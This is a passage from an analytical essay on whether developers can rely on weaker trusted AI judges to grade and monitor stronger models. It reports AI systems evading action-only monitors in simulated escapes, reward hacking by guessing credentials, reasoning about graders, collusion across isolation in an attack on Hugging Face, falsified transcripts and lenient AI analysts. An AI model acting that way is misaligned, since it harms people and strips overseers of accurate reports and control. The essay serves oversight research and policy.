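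There is better evidence that the pace has doubled. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's update in early 2026, reports that the horizon doubled every seven months under the old estimate, but has doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024. Under the old trend, an evaluated model could handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as a judge released a year earlier could, and under the new trend, more than ten times as long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

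The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, finds a similar doubling in the pace of improvement on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The pace about doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, around the arrival of models that reason at length, and for Anthropic's in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, at a different time, rather than repeatedly.

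Others think progress will keep accelerating because AI now does much of the research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post on a letter from UK AISI to the prime minister, says that AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

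In the earlier example, a doubled pace with a 12-month lag means a gap of 360 points and an 11% chance of winning an even game. Doubling seems a more sensible planning assumption than a sevenfold speed-up, though a developer should measure the pace on the kind of work the judge will grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

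### How long does it take to trust a model?

There is much less evidence about the lag. Developers publish release dates and benchmark scores, but not how many months they need before they'd rely on a model as a trusted judge. The closest measurement is for open-weight models, which a developer might prefer as judges because anyone can inspect them. UK AISI found that recent open models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. At 15 points a month, a lag of four to seven months is 60 to 105 points, which gives the judge a 35 to 41% chance in an even game. The lag shortened by only about a third, which isn't enough to offset a doubling in the pace of improvement. The developer would also still have to vet the open model after its release, which would add to the lag.

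The length of the lag depends on how a model earns trust. If it does so through a long record of use without signs of bad faith, spending more money can't shorten the lag. Tests and inspection could in principle be faster, but Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the rising price of computing power are straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models, while the models' abilities become harder to measure. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the same difficulty with measurement.

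Testing dangerous models can also go wrong. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. A pause of weeks adds little to a year of vetting, but it matters a lot if a developer is trying to cut vetting to a few months.

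Some grounds for trust are also becoming weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for UK AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are eroding, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes without writing out any working, while GPT-6 Astra can do this with problems that would take about 40 minutes. In simulated escapes from a weakly protected environment, fewer than 15% of earlier models' attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that checked only their actions, compared with 32% for the newest model the institute tested and 45% for Claude Mythos 5.2, not counting the episodes in which a model refused to try.

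Developers who vet models by reading their reasoning will learn less from a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing its reasoning down. They then have to find other evidence, which probably takes longer, or settle for an older judge.

The lag grows fastest if a developer trusts only models that are too weak to scheme, the criterion Shlegeris proposed. At some point every new model will fail that test. The developer must then keep using the last model that passed, and the lag grows by a month every month. In the example with 15 points a month, a judge that starts 12 months behind would be 24 months behind after a year and 36 months behind after two. Its chance of winning an even game would fall from 26% to 11% and then to 4%, even if the pace of progress stayed the same. Under this criterion, the cost is bound to grow unless the old judge already grades the task as well as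 anything could.

### Trained judges go out of date

A developer with a small trusted judge would probably train it further on examples of good and bad grading, because this can make a small model grade better than a larger one that has only a prompt. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well these judges grade answers from newer models. They took difficult mathematics problems with known answers and collected solutions from two groups of models. The older, weaker group got 17 to 26% of the problems right on the first try, and the newer, stronger group got 42 to 50%. The judge then had to pick the correct solution from pairs in which the same model had written one right and one wrong.

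The researchers trained models with 8 to 24 billion parameters in three ways, producing nine judges. All nine were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the newer models' answers than on the older models' answers they had trained on. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than judges trained on the older ones.

Another comparison suggests that the judges struggled mostly with answers unlike the ones they had trained on, rather than with stronger models' answers in general. Eight of the nine judges that trained on the newer answers were *more* accurate on those than on the older models' answers. A developer can therefore fix the problem by training judges on newer examples.

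Singh and colleagues tested this by taking three judges trained on the older answers and giving them some further training on the newer ones. The table shows how many points less accurate these judges were on the newer answers than a judge trained only on those answers, before and after the further training.

| Judge | Lead over the old judge | Lead over the updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7.0 | 3.3 |
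| Ministral, 8 billion | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 4.4 | 0.7 |

The update recovered nearly all of the loss for two of the judges. Judges trained on the newer answers also remained good at grading older ones, with changes ranging from a 3.3-point loss to a 2.1-point gain. A developer can therefore usually replace a judge and still make meaningful comparisons with past results.

This is good news for a developer who wants to keep using an ageing model as the trusted judge. But the update requires right and wrong answers from the new policy with reliable labels, and developers lack such labels for essays and research plans. A teacher model also wrote the sample gradings that the judges learned from. If only the untrusted strong model is good enough to write them, the trusted judge could learn its errors, deliberate or not.

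New questions hurt some judges' accuracy more than new answers did. Nearly every judge was less accurate on questions it had never seen than on new answers to questions from its training, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. Better policies bring both new questions and new answers, because developers give them harder tasks. The experiments cover about one generation of small models, so they don't show whether the losses add up over several generations if the judge isn't updated.

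### Why the cost may not grow

In Wang's small-scale experiments, judge hacking seemed to depend more on the judge's ability than on the capability gap. If that holds for larger models, the gap matters less than the projection implies, and a developer who replaced the trusted judge with a better one every year would make hacking harder each time, even though the policy had also improved.

In three of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, the overseer gained more from general ability than its opponent did, so with a constant lag and a constant pace its chances would improve over time. Suppose that each point of general ability adds 1.2 points to the judge's skill at its game and 1.0 to the policy's. If both gain 15 points of general ability a month, the judge catches up by 3 points a month, or 36 a year. In Backdoor Code the opponent gains more, so the judge would lose ground even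 if its lag never changed. A developer therefore needs to know how much each side gains from general ability on the task in question, as well as the lag. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from general ability than its opponent.

On other tasks, a judge can become so accurate that more ability no longer helps. For example, the judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test were nearly always right when they had a verified solution to compare against. Once both the trusted judge and the strong one have reached that ceiling, using the trusted judge loses no accuracy, and further progress can't change this. An ordinary factual check or a search for personal information in a text may already be at that stage. But when models master one kind of task, developers train them on longer and harder ones, where the trusted judge's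 accuracy may again depend heavily on its ability.

Work that nobody can check automatically may be different. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's update, models keep improving quickly on coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks, but lag on tasks that need judgment. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If the evaluated models improve faster at producing such work than any judge improves at assessing it, even the newest judges will fall behind. The developer might then lose little accuracy by using the trusted judge instead of the strong one, but only because the strong one had become a poor judge too.

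## Will developers accept a weaker judge when a stronger one is available?

Developers already use weaker judges for some safety work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, an older model checked the training transcripts and the previous top model judged the main alignment audit. Developers seem much less likely to accept a weaker judge as a source of reward, because its mistakes would end up in the product they sell.

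### The alignment tax

Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to a 2019 speech by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) distinguishes whether an AI is trying to do what people want from whether it is competent. The tax is what people give up when the two conflict and they insist on an AI that is trying to do what they want.

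The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* describes two responses to the tax, paying it or reducing it. A developer pays it by grading with a trusted judge and accepting the extra mistakes. Critics and weak-to-strong training are ways to reduce it, and a good reason to trust the strong judge would remove it.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates losses in performance, the cost of development and delays to release. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) made a similar division earlier. Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match a competing model, the performance tax is 100%.

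Asking a weak judge the same question twice often doesn't make it more accurate, because it mostly repeats its mistakes. Adding a critic worked better in the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues, and cost about a third more per grade. But the critic was the strong model, so a developer who distrusts that model would still be relying on it.

### What a weaker judge costs and saves

The biggest drawback of a weaker judge for developers is probably a worse reward signal. Wang and others have measured the effect on small models, but its size for a commercial frontier model is still guesswork.

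Anthropic has reported a related problem from its production training, in tasks where Claude operates a computer through its graphical desktop. Some tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, and training rewarded attempts to get in anyway, for example by guessing "admin". In a separate test that Anthropic later built for this behaviour, all its production models tried to guess credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something worse in about 20% of runs. An audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either encouraged cheating or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic removed those environments until it could fix them.

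Anthropic had tested these environments before training, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the tricks. It also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its testing. The older models were searching for loopholes rather than grading answers, so this is only indirect evidence about weak judges, but relying on them was the same kind of mistake. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these tricks when they get much more computing time and better tools and prompts. More computing can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost by using a weaker judge.

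The time human checking takes depends mostly on the length of the work. Catching a judge that misgrades 1% of items takes about 299 random checks, or 75 hours at 15 minutes each. But an agent's transcript of one million tokens (word pieces) is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours. Reading 299 such transcripts would take about 15,000 hours.

Nobody seems to have measured how much a trusted judge delays a release. Leike writes that OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3 and could later do similar work in three, but those figures cover the whole alignment process. Vetting a judge may be getting slower, because models increasingly recognize tests. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that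 affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

But a smaller judge is cheaper to run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A grading call with 3,000 input and 500 output tokens would cost 4.4 cents, or $44,000 for a million calls. A judge at a tenth of the price would save $39,600, which would pay for the 75 hours of human checking at any wage below about $500 an hour. A developer running its own model pays less than the list price, so it would save less. Even the full saving wouldn't come close to paying for 15,000 hours of reading.

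### Which models grade Claude

For the main alignment audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which an investigator model put Mythos 5.1 into difficult situations, such as a user asking for help with something harmful. Mythos 5 and a version of it trained only to be helpful served as the investigators. Mythos 5, the direct predecessor of Mythos 5.1, was also the judge, and scored each session on several dozen qualities.

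This keeps the capability gap small, but the judge and policy come from the same model line, as in the tests by Lynch and colleagues, where Claude judges mislabelled refusals. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its audit, including unrealistic scenarios and too few very long conversations, but none concerns the judge's motives.

Mythos 5 rated itself as more misaligned than Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 as slightly more misaligned than Claude Opus 5. These results are evidence against crude favouritism towards its own behaviour, but they provide little evidence about faults that all Claude models share and that a Claude judge might not regard as faults.

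Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check training itself for episodes in which the model being trained had cheated and been rewarded for it. In a large group of coding environments, Opus 4.8 found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Anthropic may have chosen an older judge because using the same one for every model makes these figures comparable.

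However, if newer models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, a fixed judge will report less cheating even when the true rate hasn't changed. Nothing in Anthropic's figures shows that this happened, and Opus 4.8 flagged attempted cheating in at least 20% of episodes for every model on the environments they shared.

Models also reason about their graders during training. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, most of the long coding episodes contained reasoning about a grader that the prompt had never mentioned. The rate was only about 5% in the environments meant to teach good values, but this is more worrying because a model that reasons about the grader there may learn to produce what the grader rewards rather than the values themselves.

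Another Anthropic system card has a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", so Anthropic has also had a Claude model comment on an alignment assessment of Claude.

Using in-house models for oversight seems to be common beyond Anthropic. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. The post proposes six claims for outsiders to test, including that the monitors would detect an agent working against its developer and that the monitors are trusted. A weak monitor could easily meet the trust claim but fail the detection claim, and a strong one could do the opposite.

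### METR's "slop-vestigation"

Outside investigators can face the same choice, as METR did after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test but found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

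The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 working years. They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute during the work.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the attackers. About 5% of the agents involved were running it, and nearly all the rest were running an unreleased research model. METR had one OpenAI model read the transcripts of another's misbehaviour, and in some cases of its own.

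The analysts made ordinary mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check because the messages made little sense without their context.

Other mistakes were less random and leaned toward leniency. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst reading its transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the problem because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was actually the message board the attacking agents were using.

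METR saw no evidence that either analyst lied, but it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it at some point. Reading about agents that worked together against their instructions might even have made the analysts more inclined to do the same. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she and her colleagues don't believe the AI deceived them but can't confirm it.

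A weaker trusted model would probably not have solved this. METR thinks that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors GPT-5.6 Sol made, and an older model would presumably have made more of them. A strong model from another company might have been a better choice, since it had taken no part in the attack, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. A more practical improvement would have been to have a second model recheck a random sample of the findings and people settle any disagreements.

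No judge could have relied fully on the transcripts either. The attacking agents believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they researched ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Around 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but these were all small trials and easy to spot.

### Does competition rule out the weaker judge?

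Leike argues that companies in a very competitive market can't afford a large alignment tax unless everyone has to pay it. Customers can easily switch models, so a company that charges 10% more than a competitor could lose many of them. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

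An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose there are two developers, and each one that uses a trusted judge lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, which is worth 2 to each of them. If only one developer uses a trusted judge, its rival also takes customers worth 3 from it. The table shows what one developer gains.

| | Rival uses trusted judge | Rival uses strong judge |
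|---|---|---|
| Developer uses trusted judge | 4 | −1 |
| Developer uses strong judge | 5 | 0 |

The developer does better with the strong judge whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both choose the strong judge and get 0, when they could have had 4 each by using the trusted one. A rule requiring this would make both better off. But if the lost customers were worth only 1, the trusted judge would be the better choice even for a developer acting alone. The choice therefore depends on whether the loss of customers exceeds the developer's own benefit from being safer. The example also assumes that the trusted judge is safer, which holds only when the strong judge is quite likely to cover for a misbehaving policy and the stakes are high.

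Developers have accepted measurable losses for safety. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards against misuse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic published both versions' scores, and that the safeguards lowered Fable's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Customers do notice such losses, and when the previous Fable model's safeguards passed some of the hardest tasks to an older model, users complained that Fable had become less intelligent.

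OpenAI has also accepted a delay. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision is good evidence that a leading company will delay a product over a bad test result, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence about which judges a company will choose, because OpenAI could act only on problems its tests had found. A company might shelve a model that fails an alignment test and still prefer not to adopt a more trustworthy judge that could fail more models.

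Safer training can also make a product better. Leike recalls that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size without the same training. The closest parallel for judges is catching reward hacking. A coding agent that tampers with tests or guesses passwords is a worse product, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for judges that catch this behavior. They have no such reason to worry about a judge's mistakes if customers are happy with the work and the mistakes concern only things customers never see.

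Competition also matters less when developers aren't selling the judge's grades. Leike makes this point about using AI for alignment research. If such work costs 1% of what a new model costs to develop, and a safer method adds ten times that amount, the total is still only 11% of the development cost. Grading safety tests is similar, because a slower or more expensive judge doesn't make the product worse. But extra money improves accuracy only if there is something useful to spend it on, such as human checks or better tools for the trusted judge.

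Developers are therefore more likely to accept a trusted judge for safety tests and monitoring than for assigning reward in training. The stronger judge would then still assign reward, so its errors, accidental or deliberate, would shape the next model.

### What the rules require

None of the main AI rules in the United States or the European Union seems to restrict which model may serve as a judge. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, comes closest. According to Reuters, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could in principle cover the choice of judge.

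California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also addresses their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. A judge that covers for another model would be a clear case of this, but the law lets the developer decide how to respond. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

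The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A company could read that as a reason to use the strongest judge available, since an older one isn't the latest. The Act doesn't specify whether a judge that might have its own aims counts as state of the art.

### What outside audits could change

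Developers don't have to show outsiders how they grade their models. Most of what is known about the Hugging Face attack became public because OpenAI chose to share it, and Platformer notes that no rule required that level of detail.

Leaders of the main AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. One of the four, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and study, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine oversight. They may publicly describe the conditions and limits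 of their work.

Access to training matters most for judges that provide reward. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for during reinforcement learning. A test of the finished model may not show how that happened. Apollo therefore proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs, including the training environments, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. METR asked for similar access after the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder reports that METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

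With that access, an auditor could list which model graded what, have people and an unrelated model regrade a random sample, and check whether the judge's verdicts change when its instructions describe different consequences. Developers have little reason to do this on their own. Publishing the results for every company would also weaken the competitive argument, because no company would lose ground by being the only one to check.

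Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that audits may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Auditors also need AI judges, which may come from the company they are auditing. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

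An independent judge built for this purpose would avoid some of these problems. Steinhardt plans to train a separate oversight model at Transluce, a research organization, on the results of many experiments on the model it oversees. Each experiment is a computer program, so running it gives the correct label, and people can rerun the code behind any answer. Users would trust the model because they could check its answers, and it could be as capable as necessary. But some of the programs themselves use a judge, such as the small Qwen model in Steinhardt's sandbagging test. If Qwen rates the replies wrongly, the label still correctly records what the program returned.
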